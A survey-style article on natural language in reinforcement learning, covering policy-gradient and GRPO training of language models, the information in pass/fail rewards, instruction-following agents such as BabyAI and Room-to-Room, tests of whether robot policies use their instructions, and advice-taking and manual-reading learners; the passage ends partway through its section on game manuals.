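# Natural language in reinforcement learning: as task, reward, policy and feedback

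## Reinforcement learning and the places where language can enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated house or a set of mathematics problems, and a learning rule raises the probability of the actions that earned higher scores. Researchers applied the method to backgammon and machine control in the 1990s, and later to video games and Go. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now rely on it to improve how their models reason and follow instructions.

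For much of that history, a designer wrote a scoring function in code, and the agent had to discover everything else by acting. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have added natural language in stages, first to advise the agent or state its task, then to derive the score, then to let the agent act and reason in words, and most recently to give it written comments to learn from.

### States, actions and rewards

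At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. For a household robot the state might be a camera image, the actions motor commands, and the reward 1 when the cup stands on the table and 0 until then. The standard formal description is the Markov decision process, which Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, write as a tuple:

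$$\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step, a single real number. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action.

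The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. It tries to maximise the expected value of the return, the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{k+1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the first step adds 1 to the return, and the same reward on the eleventh step adds about 0.35.

Two further quantities measure how good a situation is. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for its expected return if it first takes action $a$. The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of that action. If a player wins 60% of games from some position, and 75% after a particular move, that move has an advantage of 0.15 (counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0).

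### From a score to a better policy

Modern policies are neural networks with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Policy gradient methods let the current policy act, look at the scores, and nudge $\theta$ so that actions which did better than a baseline become more probable and actions which did worse become less so. In one formula, where $J$ is the expected return:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \hat{A}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big]$$

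The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more probable in state $s$. The estimated advantage $\hat{A}$ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative value reverses the direction. The learning rule adds up these weighted terms over all the steps of an attempt, or rollout.

Using the raw return instead of the advantage still gives the correct update on average. But if all attempts score between 90 and 100, the update pushes the probability of every sampled action strongly upwards, and the better actions win out only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action removes much of this noise without changing the average update, as Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

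A language model fits this scheme almost unchanged. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), which makes it a policy. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the state is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, so $T$ is deterministic. The rollout stops when the model emits an end marker or reaches its length limit. In mathematics or programming, the reward usually comes only at the end, from a check such as a comparison with a known answer or a unit test (a "verifiable" reward).

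The remaining step is to estimate the advantage. Traditionally, this means training a second network to predict $V$, which takes a lot of memory and compute when the policy is a large language model. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which avoids the second network. The model answers the same problem several times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline.

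If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean reward is 0.25. The correct rollout gets an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and each wrong one gets $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. So if one of the wrong rollouts contained nine sound steps and an error in the tenth, the update penalizes all ten equally.

GRPO in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, which turns the advantages into roughly 1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues argue that this division is a mistake because it gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always or nearly never solved. They also object to GRPO's averaging over the length of each answer, because a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages long wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both operations. Bay and Yearick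 instead treat dividing by the standard deviation as a choice of objective. In their simulation, GRPO lifted the hardest quarter of problems to a 99% solve rate, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. Each "problem" in that simulation was a single adjustable probability, so the result checks the algebra but doesn't show how a real language model would perform.

If all four rollouts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the score produces no update. Four successes also produce no update, since each advantage is $1 - 1 = 0$. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group get the same score with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. When $p = 0.01$, this happens in 96% of groups of four and just over half of groups of 64.

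Such problems are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems for which others had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 tries. Groups of four would be unanimous on 59% of the problems and groups of eight on 44%. About 11% of the problems had a recorded success rate of exactly 0 or 1, and for those the formula predicts no signal at any group size. DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements. This avoids wasted updates, but it requires extra rollouts, and the model learns nothing from the discarded failures.

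### Measuring how far a model has moved

Training on a score can pull a language model a long way from where it started, and developers often want to limit the drift. For that they need a measure of how much two models' next-token predictions differ. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to token $x$ after the same text. The sum is the average extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with $Q$ when the tokens come from $P$. Suppose that after "The door is" one model gives "open" 90% and "locked" 10%, while another gives each 50%. The divergence is about 0.53 bits if the first model is $P$ and about 0.74 bits if the second is $P$, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

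The training objective becomes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the current policy and a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. The penalty matters most when the reward comes from a reward model, a network that predicts the score a judge would give, because its predictions are reliable only for text similar to its training data. Liu and colleagues omit the penalty when a fixed rule checks the answers, since the rule stays as accurate as the policy changes. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, only the penalty updates the policy, pulling it back towards the reference model.

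### How little a pass/fail reward carries

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a learner can get from a pass or a fail. If success has probability $p$, one outcome carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of exactly one bit at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.08 bits, because a failure was nearly certain anyway. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* sets this beside ordinary supervised learning, where the learner sees the right answer itself and gains $-\log_2 p$ bits. At one in a hundred that comes to 6.6 bits, some eighty times as much.

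The gap is wider when measured per token. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of its pre-training, the initial phase in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text. A reasoning rollout of 10,000 tokens yields at most one bit in total. For long tasks that need a million tokens per attempt, he estimates that pre-training provides on the order of a million times more information per token than RL. He notes that these figures are upper limits. A model may not absorb all the available information, partial credit can raise the limit, and a bit about whether the task succeeded may be more valuable than a bit about the wording of a casual comment.

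*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives some experimental support to the idea that the reward carries little information. The company's researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. When they repeated the training but adjusted only a small add-on of 3 million parameters, the model reached the same peak accuracy as when they adjusted the whole network. This result fits the information argument well, but it would also fit any other reason why a small change to the model suffices, so it does not confirm the bit count.

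Reinforcement learning can still improve language models quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) cites strong gains after as few as ten updates. Its explanation, which it labels speculative, is that the few bits reinforcement learning supplies all concern success at the task, whereas most of what pre-training supplies concerns the next word of arbitrary text. The essay concedes that the method depends on a strong starting model that already succeeds sometimes. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early observation consistent with this: reinforcement learning made its 7-billion-parameter model's majority answer more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one of many answers was right.

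So the shortage is worst on problems that the model hardly ever solves, and a written comment can add the most there. Four programs that crash all get a reward of 0 and produce no update, although the compiler may have printed four different error messages, each with a line number. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such text with "a single bit of information per rollout" and places it between a score and a full demonstration, because it is more informative than a score and easier to obtain than a worked solution. On Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, a comment of twenty tokens could carry up to 60 bits, though some of those would encode phrasing, and the learner still has to connect the words to the mistake.

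### Four jobs for language

Language can have four roles in a Markov decision process. The simplest is task input. An instruction such as "go to the red door" becomes part of the state, along with what the agent sees, and the policy must learn to act differently when the instruction changes. Manuals and hints can be added to the state in the same way.

Language can also be the source of the reward. Someone describes success in words, or says which of two attempts is better, and a program turns that into the number $R$. When language is the policy medium, the actions and any reasoning steps before them are text. This is true of every language model trained with GRPO.

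Unlike the other uses of language, written feedback, meaning text about a particular attempt, has no place in the tuple, and $R$ can return only a number. To use a sentence such as "you forgot the case of an empty list", a researcher has to put it into the state for another try, turn it into a training target, or compress it into a score and lose most of its content.

Luketina and colleagues divide the field by whether the task requires language. In language-conditional learning it does, because the instruction defines the goal or the agent must read or write text to act. In language-assisted learning the agent could in principle manage without the text but learns faster with it. Their example is a video game in which a note explains that a key opens doors of its own colour. Deleting the text shows the difference, since removing "go to the red door" leaves no task, while removing the note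 about keys only makes the game harder. They allow that a single system can belong to both categories. They also separate text about the task at hand from general knowledge of the world, such as a network learns from large collections of text. Most of the systems they reviewed in 2019 used artificial sentences generated from templates, and they called for more use of pre-trained language models, which have since come to serve as the policy themselves.

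Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by when language is used. It can be used to define the problem, by fixing goals, states, actions or rewards; they call this grounding, the linking of words to things in the agent's environment. At inference time, when the model is in use, language can steer one attempt without altering the model. During training, it can change the model's parameters and so all its later behaviour. In their example, a written bug report sets a coding agent's goal and error messages guide its revisions. Its developers later retrain it on the record of good and bad attempts, which can include the same error messages.

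Sorting by time shows how long an effect lasts, but it separates methods that do the same job. The survey puts reward code written by a language model under problem definition and reward models learned from people's preferences under training, although both produce $R$. Within the training category, it usefully orders methods by how much they compress feedback, from training on complete critiques to reducing a comparison between two answers to a single number.

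The table lists the stages in roughly the order the field took them up. The dates are publication dates, and the stages overlap.

| What language does | Approximate dates | Two representative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice and background knowledge | 1996–2012 | Maclin and Shavlik's advice-taking learner (1996); Branavan and colleagues' manual-reading game player (2012) |
| States the task | 2017–2018 | Hermann and colleagues' navigation agent (2017); BabyAI, a training platform (2018) |
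| Judges behaviour, which becomes a reward | 2017–2022 | Christiano and colleagues' preference learner (2017); InstructGPT (2022) |
| Describes success, which becomes a reward | 2019–2024 | Bahdanau and colleagues' learned reward (2019); Eureka (2024) |
| Serves as the medium of action and reasoning | 2015–2025 | Narasimhan and colleagues' text-game player (2015); DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) |
| Comments on attempts while the model stays fixed | 2023 | Reflexion (2023); Self-Refine (2023) |
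| Comments on attempts and so changes the model | 2023–2026 | Scheurer and colleagues' training on revised answers (2023); RLTF, by Song and colleagues (2026) |

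## Giving the agent its task as a written instruction

An agent with one fixed goal doesn't need a written instruction. If the goal changes between attempts, such as from fetching a key to opening a door, the designer has to specify the current goal, usually with a sentence. The reward then also depends on that sentence. For example, walking to the red door earns 1 if the instruction is "go to the red door" and 0 if it is "go to the blue door".

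To build such an agent, researchers choose the sentences, turn them into numbers and combine those numbers with what the agent sees. They then train the policy on a reward for completing the task and test it on new instructions.

### Reward in place of annotated examples

Many early instruction-following programs translated sentences into a formal language, and people had to label training sentences with the correct actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Branavan, Chen and colleagues, 2009) replaced most of that labelling with a reward. Its program learned to carry out the instructions in Microsoft's troubleshooting articles in Windows 2000. At each step it chose some words of the current sentence, a command such as left-click or type, and an object on the screen, with about 27 options per action. The policy was a weighted sum of 4,438 hand-designed features,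 such as how closely a word matched a button's label, and policy gradient training adjusted the weights.

Checking whether an article had fixed the computer was too hard to automate, so the researchers used a rougher signal. If no word of the next sentence matched anything on the screen, an earlier step had probably gone wrong, and the attempt earned −1. Otherwise the reward was positive, and it rose with the share of words the program had turned into commands and fell with the number of actions.

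On 40 new articles, the program got 65% of actions and 38% of whole articles right. Left-clicking the first object named in each sentence got 29% of actions right, so the program learned a good deal even from the rough reward. When the correct actions were labelled for all 70 training articles, it got 76% of actions and 53% of whole articles right. With labels for only 20 of the 70, it got 72% and 48%.

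### Template sentences or people's own words

The Windows articles contained at least six ways of saying "click Internet options on the Tools menu". Later researchers mostly gave up such variety when they moved to neural networks that learn from images or grids. According to Luketina and colleagues, human-written instructions never became standard in reinforcement learning because these networks need so many attempts. A program can generate unlimited template sentences and, because each has a known meaning, check whether the agent complied.

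*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known platform of this kind. Its agent moves through a two-dimensional grid of rooms with balls, boxes, keys and doors. A small grammar supplies four verb phrases (go to, pick up, open, put next to), six colours, location phrases such as "behind you", and the connectors "and", "then" and "after". It can produce $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ different instructions. But its only expression for lifting an object is "pick up", so training on it does not teach an agent what "grab" means.

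The choice of surrounding objects matters as much as the sentences. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017), the agent can be told to "pick the pink striped ladder" in a room that also contains a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. Each wrong object matches part of the phrase, so an agent that has learned only "ladder" or only "pink striped" will often choose wrongly.

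### Joining the sentence to the picture

A neural agent first encodes its instruction. In the systems of 2017 and 2018, a recurrent network processed the words one at a time and produced a list of numbers, $x_L$, while a convolutional network turned the image into a stack of feature maps, $x_I$. Each map is a grid of numbers that are high wherever some pattern occurs, for example the colour green or the outline of a pillar.

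The simplest way to combine the picture and the instruction is to place their two sets of numbers end to end. The next layer adds a weighted sum of the picture numbers to a weighted sum of the word numbers. In that layer, the words can only shift the result and can't make the network respond to green and ignore red, so later layers have to learn that selection.

Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, made the selection explicit by multiplying:

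$$a = \sigma(W x_L + b), \qquad M[i,j,k] = a_i \, x_I[i,j,k]$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $a_i$ scales feature map $i$. For "go to the green pillar", the network can set $a_i$ high for the green and pillar maps and low for the others. The researchers inspected the trained gates and found one that responded to instructions about pillars and another that responded to armour.

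They compared the two methods, using networks of almost the same size, in rooms built with the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent had to reach one of five objects. In the hardest setting, the agent and the objects started at random places, so the target might be out of sight. The gated agent reached the right object in 83% of episodes and the concatenating agent in 24%, little better than choosing an object at random. When the objects were in a row in front of the agent, both methods scored 100% on instructions from training, so the gate helped most when the agent had to search for the objects as well as choose the right one.

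BabyAI's agent uses a closely related method, FiLM, which computes two numbers from the instruction for each feature map $x_i$, then multiplies the map by one and adds the other, giving $\gamma_i x_i + \beta_i$.

### One instruction, from sentence to reward

Take the BabyAI-style instruction "put the blue key next to the green ball".

1. The platform places the key, the ball and some distracting objects in a room, and the grammar produces the sentence.
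2. At every step the agent receives the sentence and the 7 × 7 grid cells in front of it. Three integers describe each cell: the type of object, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked.
3. The instruction sets the FiLM multipliers and offsets, which modify the features of the grid. A recurrent memory keeps track of what the agent has already seen.
4. The policy outputs a probability for each action, such as turning, moving forward or picking something up, and the agent samples one.
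5. A verifier checks whether the blue key now lies beside the green ball. If it does, the episode ends with a reward of $1 - 0.9\,n/n_{\max}$, where $n$ is the number of steps taken and $n_{\max}$ the limit. With a limit of 100, success after 12 steps earns 0.892. Running out of time earns 0.

If the room holds eight different objects, and the agent can already walk, lift and drop but ignores the words, it carries one of the eight to one of the other seven and succeeds on average once in 56 attempts. By the entropy formula for a pass/fail reward, each outcome then carries about 0.13 bits. Carrying a blue box to the green ball earns 0, the same as walking into a wall, although the agent got "blue", "green" and "ball" right.

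A successful episode also leaves the meaning of each word ambiguous. The reward of 0.892 makes all the actions more probable given the whole nine-word sentence, whether "blue" means the colour or the shape of a key. The agent can learn which is right only from other episodes, with blue boxes and red keys, and each of those also yields a single number at the end.

Hermann and colleagues ran into this problem with a much easier task. Their agent stood in a room with two objects, received one word and earned 1 for the right object and −1 for the wrong one. Trained on that reward alone, it learned nothing in millions of episodes. The researchers then added prediction tasks, which provide an error to learn from without waiting for the end of an episode. The network had to predict the next image from the current image and action, and the instruction's words from the image. Together with two further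 tasks about predicting rewards and values, this let the agent learn a vocabulary of 59 words. (The published curves average the best five of 16 training settings, so a typical run did worse.)

Much of the early training time had little to do with language. An agent that already knew two object names learned twenty new ones faster than a beginner did, presumably because it had already learned to see and navigate. An agent that already knew twenty names learned new ones even faster.

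Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured how much training an agent needed to reach 99% success in BabyAI. The table gives their ranges, in thousands, for learning from a scripted expert's demonstrations and for learning from reward.

| Level | What the agent must do | Demonstrations | Reward episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Reach the red ball among grey boxes | 8–12 | 16–17 |
| GoToRedBall | Reach the red ball among objects of any kind | 50–62 | 261–334 |
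| GoToLocal | Reach whichever object the sentence names | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, sometimes described by its location | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
| PutNextLocal | Put one named object beside another | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| GoTo | Reach a named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

GoToRedBall and GoToLocal both use one room with the same sorts of distractors, but in GoToRedBall the target never changes, so the agent can ignore the sentence. In GoToLocal, where the sentence matters, the agent needed roughly three times as many reward episodes. Part of that increase must come from learning to recognise more kinds of object, so it is an upper estimate of the extra episodes needed to learn the words themselves.

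The single reward at the end is only part of the explanation. A learner trained on demonstrations sees the correct action at every step, yet it still needed about 150,000 demonstrations for GoToLocal. The network was also part of the cause. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) removed a step that blurred the positions of objects in the agent's view, and the number of reward episodes needed for GoToLocal fell from 1.3 million to about 380,000. The paper's full set of changes raised success on the hardest level from 77% to 90.4% after a million demonstrations, though it trained only one agent per level.

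Training on easier tasks first can help if they exercise the right skill. Agents that had already learned GoToLocal needed about half as many demonstrations to learn GoTo. Practice in a maze with a single object, where no reading is necessary, increased the number of demonstrations needed to between 444,000 and 602,000. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that methods would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a person could realistically teach an agent.

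### Following directions that people wrote

Navigating buildings is a harder test of language, because people describe the same route in very different ways. For *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), Anderson, Wu and colleagues paid more than 400 online workers to write directions through photographic scans of 90 real buildings. The dataset, Room-to-Room, has 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words, with a vocabulary of about 3,100 words. One instruction ends with "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall." The agent succeeds if it chooses to stop within three metres of the goal.

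In directions this long, different words matter at different points on the route, so the baseline agent used attention. At every step it recomputed a weight for each word, so "upstairs" could have a high weight at the start and "antlers" at the end. The researchers trained the agent by imitation rather than reward. At each point it learned to predict the next move on the shortest path, which gave it far more guidance than a score at the end.

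This agent reached the goal in 38.6% of attempts in buildings from its training set and 21.8% in new ones. An agent that picked a random direction and walked reached it in 16.3% of attempts in the same new buildings, so most of what the trained agent had learned did not transfer. On the separate test set, people scored 86.4% and the trained agent 20.4%. These 2017 figures are a starting point for the field. *Room-Across-Room* (2020) provided 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu, with a wider range of paths to counter known biases in the earlier datasets.

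### Testing whether the agent uses the words

A policy can score well on a benchmark while ignoring its instruction. If a certain kitchen always appears with the task of moving the salad dressing, the policy can infer the task from the image alone. To measure how much of a benchmark is solvable without words, researchers can retrain a model with the instruction removed. To test whether a trained policy depends on its instructions, they can garble them.

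In 2009, Branavan and colleagues tested a learner on a puzzle game with and without its written tutorials. The learner solved 34% of the puzzles without the text and reproduced the tutorial's solution on 45% with it, so much of its success could have come from the board alone.

*Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) did the same for Room-to-Room, replacing either the instruction or the images with zeros. When training always kept the agent on the correct route, a model without images scored 22.1% in new buildings, against 19.6% for the complete model. When the agent followed its own choices during training, and so saw the consequences of mistakes, the complete model scored 21.8%, against about 14% with either input missing. In familiar buildings, however, the model without instructions reached 30.6%, against 38.6% for the complete model. A good score in familiar buildings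 is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows instructions.

The same weakness has appeared in vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on networks pre-trained on images and text. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given a string of random letters made almost the same movements as when it was told to put the salad dressing in the basket. These models usually learn from demonstrations, but the tests work for any policy that takes an instruction.

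How much a policy ignores its instruction depends on whether the scene already reveals the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compared groups of tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. In one group, a single scene allows ten different goals, so only the instruction identifies the right one. When the instructions were made unreadable, a policy trained on all the groups succeeded 10% of the time there, the rate expected from guessing. In another group, where the layout reveals the task, the same policy still succeeded 100% of the time. The effect also varies by model family. On that second group, unreadable instructions reduced the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$, which belongs to a different family, to between 62% and 72%.

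So these robots do respond to language. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that random sentences lowered success in all four policies it tested. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that changed instructions often made a robot perform another task from its training data, though not the one requested. For these policies, the instruction seems to work partly by retrieving a familiar movement.

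Tests that reword the instruction need particular care, because a policy that ignores language will pass them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found policies that looked robust to rewording, then replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" while both items were in the scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep fetching the soup.

Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found a similar mixture inside two robot models. Both reacted little to abstract rephrasing, which is desirable, but they also failed to react much to the names of absent objects. Empty instructions and changes to directional words had strong effects.

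The useful tests therefore come as a set:

| Change to the instruction | A policy that follows the words | A policy that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or random letters | Falls to guessing among the possible tasks | Carries on as before |
| Same words, shuffled | Does worse where word order matters | Carries on as before |
| Paraphrase | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |
| Different target, also present | Goes to the new target | Goes to the old target |

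Shuffling the words in an instruction reveals whether a policy relies only on keywords. Such a policy cannot distinguish "put the blue key next to the green ball" from "put the green key next to the blue ball", because both contain the same words.

A tester should also check what the agent does, not only whether its output changes with the instruction. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a study of a robotic endoscope, measured how much the predicted motor commands changed when the instruction was empty, shuffled or unfamiliar. They changed in all three cases, but a changed command can still be wrong, so the study added physical trials in which the endoscope had to find the requested target among competing ones.

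### New combinations of known words

Someone who knows the words "blue" and "mug" can fetch a blue mug without having heard the two words together. An agent needs this ability, called compositional generalization, because no training run can cover BabyAI's $10^{19}$ sentences.

Hermann and colleagues tested whether an agent could follow instructions about new colour–shape pairs by training it on about 90% of the pairs and keeping the rest for the test. Both objects in each test room came from the unused pairs, so the agent couldn't find the target by ruling out an object it recognised. It handled the new pairs, even when it had never met the individual words on their own. It also applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, but was less successful at applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colours.

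Chaplot and colleagues' gated agent scored 73% on 15 instructions with unseen combinations, compared with 83% on the 55 it had trained on. Each figure comes from only 100 episodes, so the ten-point gap could be due to chance. In both studies, the new instructions were short phrases about one object, so the results are little evidence of how well the agents would follow longer sentences that join several goals.

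One response is to build the rules of combination into the agent, so it doesn't have to discover them. *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies* (2021) translates a sentence into symbols. Each symbol stands for a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward for one simple goal. The agent can combine these functions by arithmetic. Suppose one function scores objects for being red and another scores them for being a ball. A red key might get 0.9 and 0.1, a blue ball 0.1 and 0.9, and a red ball 0.9 on both. Taking the lower score for each object gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent goes to the red ball without any training on that phrase.

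*Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach further with CERLLA, an agent that combines composable policies with a parser that translates the instruction. The parser learns from reward and from examples placed in a language model's prompt. On 162 tasks designed to test new combinations, CERLLA reached a higher success rate in fewer training steps than the best earlier agent without built-in composition.

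The comparison supports building in structure when the designer knows what it is. It doesn't settle the harder case of instructions such as "carry it carefully", which don't break down into a list of properties that the target object must have.

Tayal and colleagues still consider unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts the open problem in stating goals through language. They cite a 2025 result by Sakai and colleagues in which leading language models achieved about 75% coverage under compositional constraints. Coverage can't be compared with the success rates of the agents above, but the result suggests that pre-training on large amounts of text had not solved this problem by then.

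Li, Klassen and colleagues' *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2026) addresses another drawback of the BabyAI approach, its reliance on a hand-written check of whether the agent followed the instruction. Tayal and colleagues describe the method as training agents from language specifications without a manually designed reward function, so the task description also has to provide the reward.

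## Giving the agent manuals, advice and descriptions to read

A program that plays a strategy game could in principle learn everything by playing, because the game provides a score. It doesn't need written instructions, but a manual or a coach's tip can reduce how much it has to play. Because the score doesn't depend on the text, the program can learn from experience that a tip is wrong and correct for it.

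Luketina and colleagues point out that to use a manual, an agent has to find the passage relevant to its current situation and link the words to what it observes. The earliest systems avoided both problems because people wrote the advice in code.

### Advice built into the learner

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) had a person watch the agent and make suggestions in a simple programming language at any point in training. The agent was a Q-learner, a neural network that estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ for each action in the current state. The system turned each suggestion into new units in that network, and reinforcement learning continued to adjust the new units along with the old ones.

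One sample suggestion says that if an enemy is nearby to the west and an obstacle is nearby to the north, the agent should move east and then north. The system encodes this by adding two units. The first switches on when both conditions hold and raises the value of moving east. The second switches on one step later, if the agent has just moved east under the rule, and raises the value of moving north.

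The method first appeared in Maclin and Shavlik (1994), *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*. Nandivada (2000), *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on that paper, lists its results. Agents that trained for 3,000 episodes without advice earned an average total reward of 1.32. Agents that received one of four pieces of advice after 1,000 episodes and trained for 2,000 more earned between 1.72 and 2.01. The advice also changed the specific behaviour it addressed. Advice on eliminating enemies raised the average number captured from 0.15 to 0.44, and advice on what to do when surrounded lengthened survival from 32.7 actions to 46.2. It made little difference whether the advice came at the start or after 2,000 episodes.

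Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted people to give such tips in English. In their task, a part of simulated robot soccer, three players try to keep the ball from two opponents and earn a constant reward for every moment they succeed. The player with the ball either holds it or passes to a teammate. Whenever the conditions of a piece of advice are met, the program adds 2.0 to the learned value of the recommended action, or subtracts 2.0 if the advice is against it.

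The agent can unlearn bad advice without anyone withdrawing it. Suppose its learned values are 10 for holding and 11 for passing. Advice to hold adds 2 to the value of holding, so the agent holds. If holding really brings only 10, the agent gradually lowers its own estimate to 8. The total with the advice is then 10, and the agent passes again.

The researchers tried four tips, with five training runs for each:

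- Holding the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres clearly helped.
- So did passing to a teammate in an undefended quarter of the field.
- Passing along an open lane helped less.
- Avoiding passes along the edge of the field brought no consistent benefit.

The useful tips improved the final level of play but did not make learning faster. A fixed bonus that the learner can cancel should instead speed up learning and leave the final level unchanged. The difference may arise because the tips used facts missing from the learner's 13 measurements, such as whether a quarter of the field was empty, so the learner could never have fully reproduced the tips. Combining several tips usually worked less well than giving one alone, perhaps because tips that recommended different actions cancelled each other out.

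The researchers wrote the four tips directly in the formal language that soccer coaches in the simulator use, so the players in these experiments received no English. Separately, they trained a translator on 500 coaching rules paired with English versions such as "No one pass to the goalie". It translated about a third of new sentences entirely correctly.

### Learning to read a game manual

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012) dropped the translation step and gave their program the official manual of the strategy game Civilization II, which has 2,083 sentences of ordinary English. Nobody marked which sentences mattered or what the words referred to, so the program had to learn both from simulated play.

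In Civilization II, players build cities, develop technology and try to conquer their rivals. With about 18 units and 15 possible actions for each, a player has around $10^{21}$ combinations to choose from every turn. The program treated each unit's choice as independent of the others, which made the problem manageable but ruled out strategies that need coordination.

The program chose its moves by Monte Carlo search, which estimates the value of an action by playing the game forward many times from the current position. Before each move, it ran 500 simulated games against the built-in opponent. It stopped each one after 20 steps, because complete games took too long, and used the ratio of the two players' scores as the reward $R$. Each simulation updated a value function, which guided the choices in the next simulation. The program then made the move with the best average result in the simulations.

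The manual entered through the value function. For each possible action $a$ in state $s$, the program picked one sentence $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid s,a) \propto e^{\,u \cdot \phi(y,s,a)}$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features that pair words in the sentence with facts about the game, and $u$ holds their weights. A feature might be 1 when the sentence contains "river" and the unit stands beside a river. Next, the program labelled each word in the sentence as describing an action, describing a state, or neither. With $z$ for these labels, the value of the action was

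$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a,y,z)$$

Here $f$ combines features of the game and the labelled sentence, and $w$ is another set of weights. Suppose a settler is standing near a city, and the program has picked a sentence about irrigating land around cities. One feature equals 1 if the action being considered is to irrigate and the program has labelled "irrigate" as an action word. That feature is 0 for founding a new city.

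After each simulation, the program adjusted all its weights $\theta$, including those for choosing and labelling sentences:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big[R - Q(s,a)\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. If irrigating led to a better result than predicted, the link between the word and the action grew stronger, and the program became more likely to pick that sentence in similar situations. So it learned which sentences were relevant purely from whether using them helped it predict the score.

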